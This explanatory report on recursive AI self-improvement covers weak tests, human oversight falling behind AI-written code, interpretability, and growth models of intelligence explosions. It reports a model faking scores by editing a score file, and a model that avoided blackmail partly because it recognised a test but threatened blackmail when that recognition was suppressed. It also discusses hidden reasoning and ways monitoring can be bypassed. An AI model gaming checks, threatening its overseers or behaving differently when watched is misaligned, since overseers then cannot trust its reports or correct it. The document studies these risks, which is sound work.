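A self-improvement loop can make progress even with a poor test. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a test with only 16 selection tasks greatly overstated the smaller model's progress on the question task, but the model still improved by 13.7 points. With 256 tasks, it improved by 24.2 points. On a set of mathematics problems, none of the loops gained more than about 3 points, so a larger test does not help much when there are few improvements to find. Bad tests could still make self-improvement stall, because the loop would accept useless changes, reject useful ones and waste its budget, and nobody would understand the system well enough to fix it.

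Improvements become harder to detect as the system gets better. When the newer model started from a single sentence of instructions, the first rewrite brought a large improvement, and the model gained 37 to 39 points on the question task with every size of test. When it started from a competent instruction, it gained nothing with a 16-task test and a little with a 256-task test, although there were so few runs that this difference could be chance. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. If a 1-point gain takes 4,000 paired tasks, a gain of a tenth of a point takes 400,000. A loop could therefore stall while many improvements remain, because detecting them would take too many tasks.

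Alternatively, capability could keep growing where developers measure it while faults accumulate where they don't. Turchin argues that the number of internal states grows exponentially with a system's complexity, so the amount of testing needed to find hidden faults does too. Without that testing, each round of self-improvement adds more hidden faults. Suppose each accepted change has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the test does not cover. The chance of at least one such fault is about 50 percent after the 70 changes that double performance in the earlier example, and 88 percent after three doublings.

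The loop would reject faults that often affect the tested tasks, but it would keep even a serious fault that appears only in rare situations or long after the test has ended. KataGo's training, for example, kept its blind spot for rings of stones. Developers can add a test for a fault, but usually only after they discover it.

Poor tests of research judgment could hold back a system's progress towards superhuman capability across nearly all cognitive work, even while it becomes superhuman at programming or mathematics. But they do much less to prevent hidden faults, because the improvement loop can keep raising the system's score without finding any of them.

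## Why people lose track of the steps

Someone who understood a system could look for faults that its tests miss. But nobody fully understands a neural network to begin with, and an improvement loop can change it faster than people can study it, so each round makes those faults harder to look for.

### What interpretability can explain

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Researchers have narrowed it in some areas. A decade ago they examined single units of a network by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. By mid-2024 they could break down the activity of models with billions of weights into simpler patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. But Barez and colleagues warn that the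 gap could widen as models grow.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed study of this kind in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method for finding concepts that a model could readily express in words, even if it never does. At each layer, the model's activity is a list of numbers, *h*. The researchers calculate how a small change in *h* would affect the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average the results over a thousand texts to form a table, *J*. They then multiply *h* by *J* and apply the step that normally turns the last layer into word probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. Combining a small number of the activity patterns associated with individual words, typically 25 at most, can reproduce part of the model's activity. The researchers call this part the J-space.

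One test used the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes replacing the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to match. These edits are good evidence that the model uses the patterns to work out its answers.

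The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. There is no accepted way to convert that figure into the share of the model's behaviour that the method explains. When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. So the model needs the J-space for some tasks but performs many others through processes that this method doesn't show.

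The explanation is incomplete even for the J-space. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects the three. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers also cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space, or explain what decides which concepts enter it. So nobody can yet use the method to predict where a model will fail.

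Monitoring the J-space can still catch things that a test would miss. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the J-space readout as it typed the false values. Developers could use such signals to reject changes that raise the score by cheating. But the researchers do not claim that this monitoring is enough, partly because well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space. A loop that keeps rewarding the same trick might give a model that practice.

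### More changes than people can read

Much of what an improvement loop changes is ordinary code and text, which people can read if they have time. Suppose AI systems at a company make 2,000 changes a day and its reviewers can read 200 of them, or 10 percent. If output doubles three times, to 16,000 changes a day, the same reviewers can read 1.25 percent. The company would need eight times as many reviewers to read 10 percent again.

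By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company merged (accepted into its codebase) in May 2026, and about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main research platform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google also attribute at least 75 percent of their new code to AI. These figures don't measure how much of the code people still read, but some people say they don't read all of it. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who hardly looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These few remarks don't show how common the problem is.

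*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, when the study ended, AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they are added to the codebase. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

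| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, so most of the extra work went into approvals without a comment.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Less human review may therefore do little harm if the AI reviewers are good enough. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss faults that take longer to appear, and that the company may not be typical. The measures also don't cover whether anyone understands the code. A company can have reliable software while its engineers gradually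 lose track of why it works, which is all the argument about opaque systems requires.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. Over the same period, the number of reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for the others. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall to 35 percent. Much of the decline could therefore come from reviewers having the same amount of attention for more code. Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported that AI had increased the number of pull requests they had to handle, including low-effort ones from newcomers.

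Reviewers can detect a widespread problem without reading every change. Suppose 1 percent of the 16,000 daily changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers always recognise the fault when they read the change. A random sample of 200 changes has an 87 percent chance of including at least one faulty one. But on average the sample includes only two of the 160 faulty changes the systems produce that day, so the company learns that it has a problem but not where most of the faults are.

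### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Reviewers could save time by asking an AI why it made a change, or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. These explanations help only if they reflect what determined the output. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* raises the possibility that AI systems will also communicate with each other in machine-optimised code or new languages that people cannot read.

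A model can also reason without writing down the steps. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-space contained "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", but Claude wrote only the copied sentence.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anyone relying on its answer would have wrongly expected it to continue in French. Although this mismatch came from an artificial edit, it shows that a model's description of what it is doing can come from a different process than the behaviour itself.

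Unstated reasons can affect important decisions too. Researchers had previously tested whether Claude models would blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut them down, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

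However, models' statements about themselves do have some basis in their internal activity. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, it named rugby. They also split the internal patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically made up only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5 percent. The model's reports therefore reflect some of its internal activity quite well, but nearly all of the rest has little effect on them, which limits how well a self-improving system could understand itself by introspection.

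People can check a stated reason without trusting the AI that gave it. If an AI claims that a new training recipe works because it removes duplicate examples, engineers can put the duplicates back, train the model again and see whether the gain disappears. This test takes a few minutes with a small model but could take weeks with a large one, and each reason needs its own test.

### Ideas that people might never grasp

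Even an honest and complete explanation is useless to someone who cannot follow it. Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome if recursive self-improvement takes off:

1. AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists today. It proves theorems and hacks computers far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through the connections that people have already built.
2. AI acts in the physical world more directly, perhaps by running robot factories and building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
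3. AI understands the world in a fundamentally different way. People see the world changing around them but cannot grasp what is happening, even if the AI tries to explain it.

Conitzer does not know how anyone would argue that level 2 is likely but level 3 is not. One possible argument is that human intelligence is universal, so people can understand anything given enough time. He doubts this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. He compares humans to an imaginary alien species that can predict the outcome of any experiment with ordinary moving objects but has so little feel for mechanics that it never thinks of the wheel.

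The comparison shows how someone could predict a system well and still miss what it makes possible. It is weaker evidence of a limit on human understanding, since physicists can often explain why a quantum device works and where it will fail, even if they find its behavior unintuitive.

Even if people could understand any AI system given enough time, new systems may arrive before they understand the old ones. Suppose it takes two years to explain a new generation of AI, and a new generation arrives every six months. By the time the explanation is ready, the AI it describes is four generations old. More researchers could work on several generations at once, but each explanation would still arrive two years late. It took six years for chess grandmasters to learn a few of AlphaZero's ideas from inside its network, even though AlphaZero did not change during that time.

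The argument about opaque systems does not depend on level 3. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work experts could not understand. A level 1 system could also reason in familiar concepts while its weights are still as opaque as those of current models.

### When every step makes sense but the whole does not

People may understand every change and still not understand the combined effect. Suppose one change lets an agent repeat a failed test up to four times, because the test machines sometimes crash. Another change gives each run a random input, because fixed inputs were missing bugs. Both changes are sensible and easy to read, but together they let through a program that gives wrong answers for 30 percent of inputs. The program is rejected only if all five runs fail, which happens about 0.24 percent of the time.

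The 70 changes that doubled performance in the earlier example form 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three. Most of these combinations may be harmless, but someone has to know which ones are not. Effects can also depend on the model, as they did with the readable scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved.

Bodkin and colleagues cite research on "agentic entropy", a gradual drift in a whole system that people miss if they only compare the old and new versions of each piece of code.

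Engineers usually deal with this by dividing a system into parts with few connections between them. If the 70 changes are spread evenly over ten parts, there are only 210 pairs of changes within the parts, plus any interactions between parts. The software company that He and colleagues studied had about 6.5 million lines of code in more than 1,000 repositories. No engineer could know all of it in detail, but one who knows a single repository well can still predict much of its behavior.

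In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) contrasts neural networks with nearly all other engineered systems, in which people can understand each level of organisation on its own terms. Erden describes a network as a flat mass of connected units with almost no internal structure, and argues that no mainstream method reliably makes it modular. This is somewhat overstated, since the J-space is a structure that emerged during training without anyone designing it. But the J-space does not divide the network into separate parts. Far more components read from and write to its patterns than to ordinary ones, in some places about a hundred times as many, so a change there could affect many different tasks.

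### Approving what people no longer follow

When people cannot judge a change for themselves, they may approve it because an AI recommends it. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone a computer program has labelled "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to such a simple program in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it even harder to contradict a superhuman AI that recommends a still more capable successor. He gives no data on how often judges disagree with such labels.

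In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check AI agents' work in time. One response is to have more AI do the checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, saying there is no real choice but to have another copy of Astra read the first copy's output. Roon thinks people were still reading the code only a generation or so earlier.

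Deferring to an adviser who is usually right can be reasonable. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5 percent of serious faults. A person who independently finds half of those reduces the share missed to 2.5 percent, but someone who approves everything the AI approves leaves it at 5 percent. In the second case, the company is as safe as it would be with the AI reviewer alone, but its records include a human approval that added nothing. An independent reviewer takes time and sometimes rejects good changes, so a manager might prefer one who always agrees.

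Relying on AI can also make people worse at checking its work. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly more efficient on average.

Other research suggests that people check more carefully when they feel accountable for a decision. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a research project and ask the people responsible to explain, at short notice and without AI help, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on the project until they can. If people would fail the audit for a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits have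 a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail for 5 percent of projects, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company. They would also leave a large gap, because nobody would have to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the field already understands. A team could pass by explaining its code and experiments perfectly, even if the model it trained remained opaque. Bodkin and colleagues chose this standard because they consider it unreasonable to demand explanations that nobody can give.

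### Tools that could help people keep up

AI that is good enough to improve AI might also be good at explaining it. Models already summarize code, and Bodkin and colleagues mention research in which AI critiques of a model's output help human reviewers. More ambitious methods describe a network's internal activity in whole sentences instead of lists of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that these methods can express relationships that the J-space readout misses, but that they require more resources and are more likely to describe things that are not in the activity. Conitzer also says that AI-written research papers are often still hard for people to understand.

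A convincing explanation of an AI system may still be wrong. A fair test is to have people read the explanation and then predict what the system will do with inputs they have not seen. If they predict no better than people who have not read it, the explanation has not helped them understand the system.

AI could also do much of the work of interpretability research. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes human labour as the field's most pressing bottleneck. Researchers worked out by hand how parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, carry out particular tasks, but today's largest models have far too many internal patterns to analyse this way. An AI could propose explanations and test them by a method called causal scrubbing. If a component matters only in a certain way according to an explanation, the tester replaces its activity with what the explanation implies and measures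 whether the model gets worse. This test can run without people, so an AI could repeatedly test and improve its explanations on its own.

Researchers can already scan large numbers of conversations for suspicious words, because reading a model's J-space takes little extra computing once they have computed its table *J*. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field as still far from a complete science of what happens inside models. The field's methods work on narrow behaviours and smaller systems, and it is not yet known whether they can explain the general behaviour of the largest models.

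Machine-checked proofs would reduce how much people have to read. Suppose 12,000 of the 16,000 daily changes only make code faster, and each comes with a proof that the new version gives the same results as the old one. Reviewers who can read 200 changes a day would then cover 5 percent of the remaining 4,000, instead of 1.25 percent of the total. Researchers have proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. For neural networks, they have proved much narrower claims, such as that tiny changes to an image cannot alter a small network's answer. Proofs offer little help with most changes to a training recipe, because there is no formal statement to prove.

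Developers could also build systems that are readable from the start. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* suggests, for example, limiting the number of active connections or making a network pass its information through concepts that people can name. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes language models built to be easier to interpret, in which individual neurons specialise in things like sentence patterns and a character's state. These models have only five layers and were trained on simple children's stories. At this size, they can't represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world, but the results suggest a way to build larger ones.

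An improvement loop could select for systems that people can understand, for example by keeping a change only if people can still predict the new version's behaviour about as well as the old one's. Testing this would take human time for every change, so a company in a hurry would probably let an AI make the predictions instead. The loop would then select for systems that another AI can understand, whether or not people can.

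## How small gains compound in the growth models

How far people fall behind depends on how fast the systems improve. Under premise 4, gains accumulate and help to find further gains, but this feedback loop doesn't have to speed up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips already run the tools engineers use to design the next chips, and chips have not exploded in power. Each gain may help only a little with the next, which may also be harder to find. Economists use a few simple equations to work out whether the help from earlier gains outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ones, and several have recently applied them to AI.

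### The standard equation

Most of these models share an equation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as a starting point:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

*A* is some measure of an AI system's capability, and the left side is the rate at which it grows. The constant *k* sets the pace, and *r* is the returns exponent. If *r* is 0, capability rises by the same amount every month. If *r* is 1, a system that is twice as capable adds twice as much per month, so *A* grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each month. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the monthly gain grows but the percentage gain falls. If *r* is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising too.

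Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| Months for | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 6.9 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Third doubling | 7.9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Fourth doubling | 9.1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Ten doublings in total (about a thousandfold) | 121 | 60 | 35 |

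When *r* is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to about 46 months. The curve becomes vertical at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects *A* to become infinite. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, but *A* could already have grown enormously.

### Where the exponent comes from

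The value of *r* depends on how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 in which progress depends on the amount of research labour, *L*, and on what researchers have already found:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the loss from working in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only 1.52 times as much progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate of *A* that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by 24 percent each time *A* doubles.

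With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model always slows in percentage terms. That can change once AI does the research. Let *A* stand for efficiency, the amount of research labour that AI can supply per unit of computing power (compute, for short), and let *C* be the compute available. The total labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*, and putting this into Jones's equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

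If *C* stays fixed, this is the standard equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β, so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 1.52 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies percentage growth by 0.76. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long, as in the column for *r* = 1.2. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, *r* is 0.8 and progress slows down.

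Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether λ can stay constant. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. This is implausible for the huge numbers that automation could create, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. The paper still says that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion. But if λ fell from 0.6 to below 0.4 in the example as the AI workforce grew, the acceleration would end.

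### How long a generation takes

The standard equation is continuous, so every small gain in *A* immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a new model does no research until developers have designed, trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of this process the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total gain over that period is finite.

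Suppose a generation takes three months in the example with *r* = 1.2. The first five doublings take 23 months, and the sixth takes exactly three. After that, the smooth curve requires *A* to more than double within a single generation, and eventually to double many times. That growth would depend on help from successors that don't exist yet.

A stepwise version avoids this because the level of *A* at the start of each generation sets the pace for the next three months. At month 45, the smooth curve has reached 48 million times its starting level and the stepwise version about 820 times. At month 48, the smooth curve no longer has a value, while the stepwise version has reached about 1,800 times its starting level and is more than doubling with each generation. The stepwise version still grows faster than any exponential. Ord considers this kind of growth, which keeps accelerating without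 becoming vertical, much more likely than a true singularity.

A falling doubling time doesn't by itself show that *A* will grow without bound by some finite date. If a three-month generation quadruples *A*, the doubling time is one and a half months. It can keep falling while generations still take three months, as long as each multiplies *A* by more than the last. A rising growth rate isn't enough either. If *A* grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continues, *A* is still finite at every date.

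In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computer chips and work on making them faster. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so chip speed becomes infinite in a finite time. This requires the time between generations to approach zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely in reality. An agent can revise its scaffold in seconds, but better methods of training a large model from scratch take months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. Quick changes like scaffold revisions affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and would probably stop yielding improvements if everything else stayed the same.

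Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human labour, continue at a high but constant percentage rate once the time between generations could shrink no further, and finally level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with another model, in which the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration and research that gets harder can end it. In that model, organisations that share their improvements can speed each other up even if none could sustain acceleration alone.

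### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such growth could last. His 2024 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The claim can require extreme growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

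Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put in far more labour and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

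The growth models already account for ideas getting harder to find, through the parameter β. Companies had to hire the extra chip researchers, whereas an AI that becomes more efficient supplies extra research labour itself. Progress can therefore still speed up if λ is greater than β. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but they don't establish that it is greater than λ in AI research.

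The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Benjamin Jones (2025) likewise finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The limit is less strict if extra work on some research tasks can partly make up for a lack of work on others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. With the degree of substitution used in the paper, AI that can do 90 percent of the tasks could raise research output to at most 366 times the human level, rather than 10 times. However efficient the AI becomes, output can't exceed that ceiling unless AI takes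 over more of the remaining tasks. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and its share of the tasks both grow fast enough.

A bottleneck can also lie in the system the researchers are improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training requires two processes and AI can speed up only one. If the two initially need equal amounts of compute, making one 100 times more efficient makes training overall only 1.98 times more efficient. Progress may seem to take off and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, and less with designing new network architectures.

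Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in compute has brought at most linear progress on measures such as chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Ord notes that the Elo rating used in chess is logarithmic. Every 400 points gained multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The contrast between exponential compute and linear progress therefore disappears for chess, but each further step still required several times as much compute.

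Even a period of acceleration wouldn't prove that the acceleration will last. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated past population growth to an infinite world population in 2026. Population growth slowed instead. He makes the same objection to Chalmers, who supports the proportionality thesis by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could have designed. One example from early computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still ahead, is weak evidence of the returns after many rounds of self-improvement. Ord agrees that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

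Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The argument about opaque systems doesn't depend on AI surpassing people by orders of magnitude, so his objections are weaker against its conclusion than against an intelligence explosion. However, nobody knows how large an improvement the argument requires.

### Whether intelligence depends on its environment

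François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, has argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence is only one part of a larger system of bodies, tools and culture. A human brain in an octopus might not survive beyond a few days, he says, and a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would not develop science. He also notes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't solve the world's major problems. In his view, improving an AI's intelligence alone would achieve as little as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else.

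In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs experience of its environment but argues that this doesn't tell us how much it needs. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed only three days of self-play to overtake human players. He also rejects using the most gifted humans to infer the limits of intelligence, because the same reasoning would imply that humans can't build rockets, since even the smartest chimpanzees don't.

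The chimpanzee comparison is a strong answer to the claim that the environment makes a large jump in ability impossible. But it gives no reason to expect a quick jump, since evolution took millions of years. AlphaGo Zero improved quickly, but AI research lacks the exact rules and fast trials of Go.

Chollet's other main argument is that civilisation already improves itself and yet makes only linear progress. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this about recent science but blames bureaucracy. He also replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. Jones's equation suggests another explanation, that physicists had already made the easier discoveries. If so, AI physicists would also find the remaining ones harder.

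Yudkowsky expects faster thinking to bring less than proportional gains. He guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster, and that making their computers 1,000 times faster instead would make it at most 5 times faster. If thinking faster counts as supplying more labour, the first guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, so progress would accelerate if β was below that. But a thousand researchers would probably achieve less than one who thinks a thousand times faster, because they would have to coordinate.

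### Compute that more AI labour cannot replace

AI systems that do research need compute to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

If a company's chips are already running their maximum of 100 experiments a week, having ten times as many AI researchers won't increase that number. The researchers might choose better experiments, but if each one became twice as informative, research would be only twice as fast. Once the best 100 experiments were on the schedule, further labour would add almost nothing. The formula *r* = 1 + λ − β leaves out this limit because it treats all the available compute as a source of research labour.

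More efficient training partly makes up for the shortage of compute, because experiments then need less of it to reach a given level of performance. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but not if they have to test each idea at the scale of the largest ones. Researchers have tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute by looking at changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. They add that a shortage of good training data could hold back capability in a similar way.

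Compute doesn't have to stay fixed for long, because a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback, along with research in other fields that supports AI. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if automation advances fast enough. Ord's objection about generation time applies to continuous models like this one, and especially to chip production, since companies have to build factories before they can use the extra chips.

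Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop would be enough on its own to sustain an acceleration: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production has the best odds, but it is also the most physical loop and would probably take the longest to complete a cycle.

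### Estimates of the exponent

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent 1 + λ − β, and some also call the ratio *r*. The ratio and the exponent are above 1 in the same cases, but their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

The ratio is convenient because, during steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast efficiency grows. They also report that each year, staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold and the total stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. The last column of the table assumes research effort triples every year.

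| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.14 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.10 |

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, so whether the model predicts an acceleration depends on the choice of estimate. Better data would help, but companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their models, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

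In the most recent calculation, Tadepalli estimates that the return on efficiency, which corresponds to λ/β, is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on expanding the share of research tasks that AI can do is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli infers this figure from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Both returns must exceed 1 for a lasting acceleration, and both did in 49 percent of the simulations.

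Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest progress, and in 85 percent of those in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so its 49 percent estimate is too high if those shortages turn out to matter.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for the acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, would have to make AI research and development at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents came out, or about 60 percent of what is needed. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough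 but has been getting stronger, and stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

### What the equations leave out

In the version that gives *r* = 1 + λ − β, *A* measures efficiency, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. If *A* rises a thousandfold, the same compute can supply a thousand times as much research labour of the same quality. Tadepalli objects that such models let quantity substitute for quality without limit. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers.

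Cheap labour can still achieve a lot in an improvement loop, because more labour means more trials. Ord also treats the efficiency model as a lower bound, because AI could work on increasing its intelligence as well. But even unlimited compute might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks with no clear way to score the results. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. So an explosion in *A* would not guarantee superhuman capability across nearly all cognitive work.

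None of these equations has a term for understanding, so it could affect growth only through the other quantities. If researchers find new ideas more easily when they know why the old ones worked, losing that knowledge would raise β. If a company spent two months studying each new model before using it for research, a three-month generation would take five months, and the company would complete 40 percent fewer generations per year.

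AI could reach superhuman capability even if *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.8, *A* grows a thousandfold in about ten years, unless it reaches a ceiling first. Ord adds that progress could be dangerously fast even if AI only sped it up by a constant factor, since a tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

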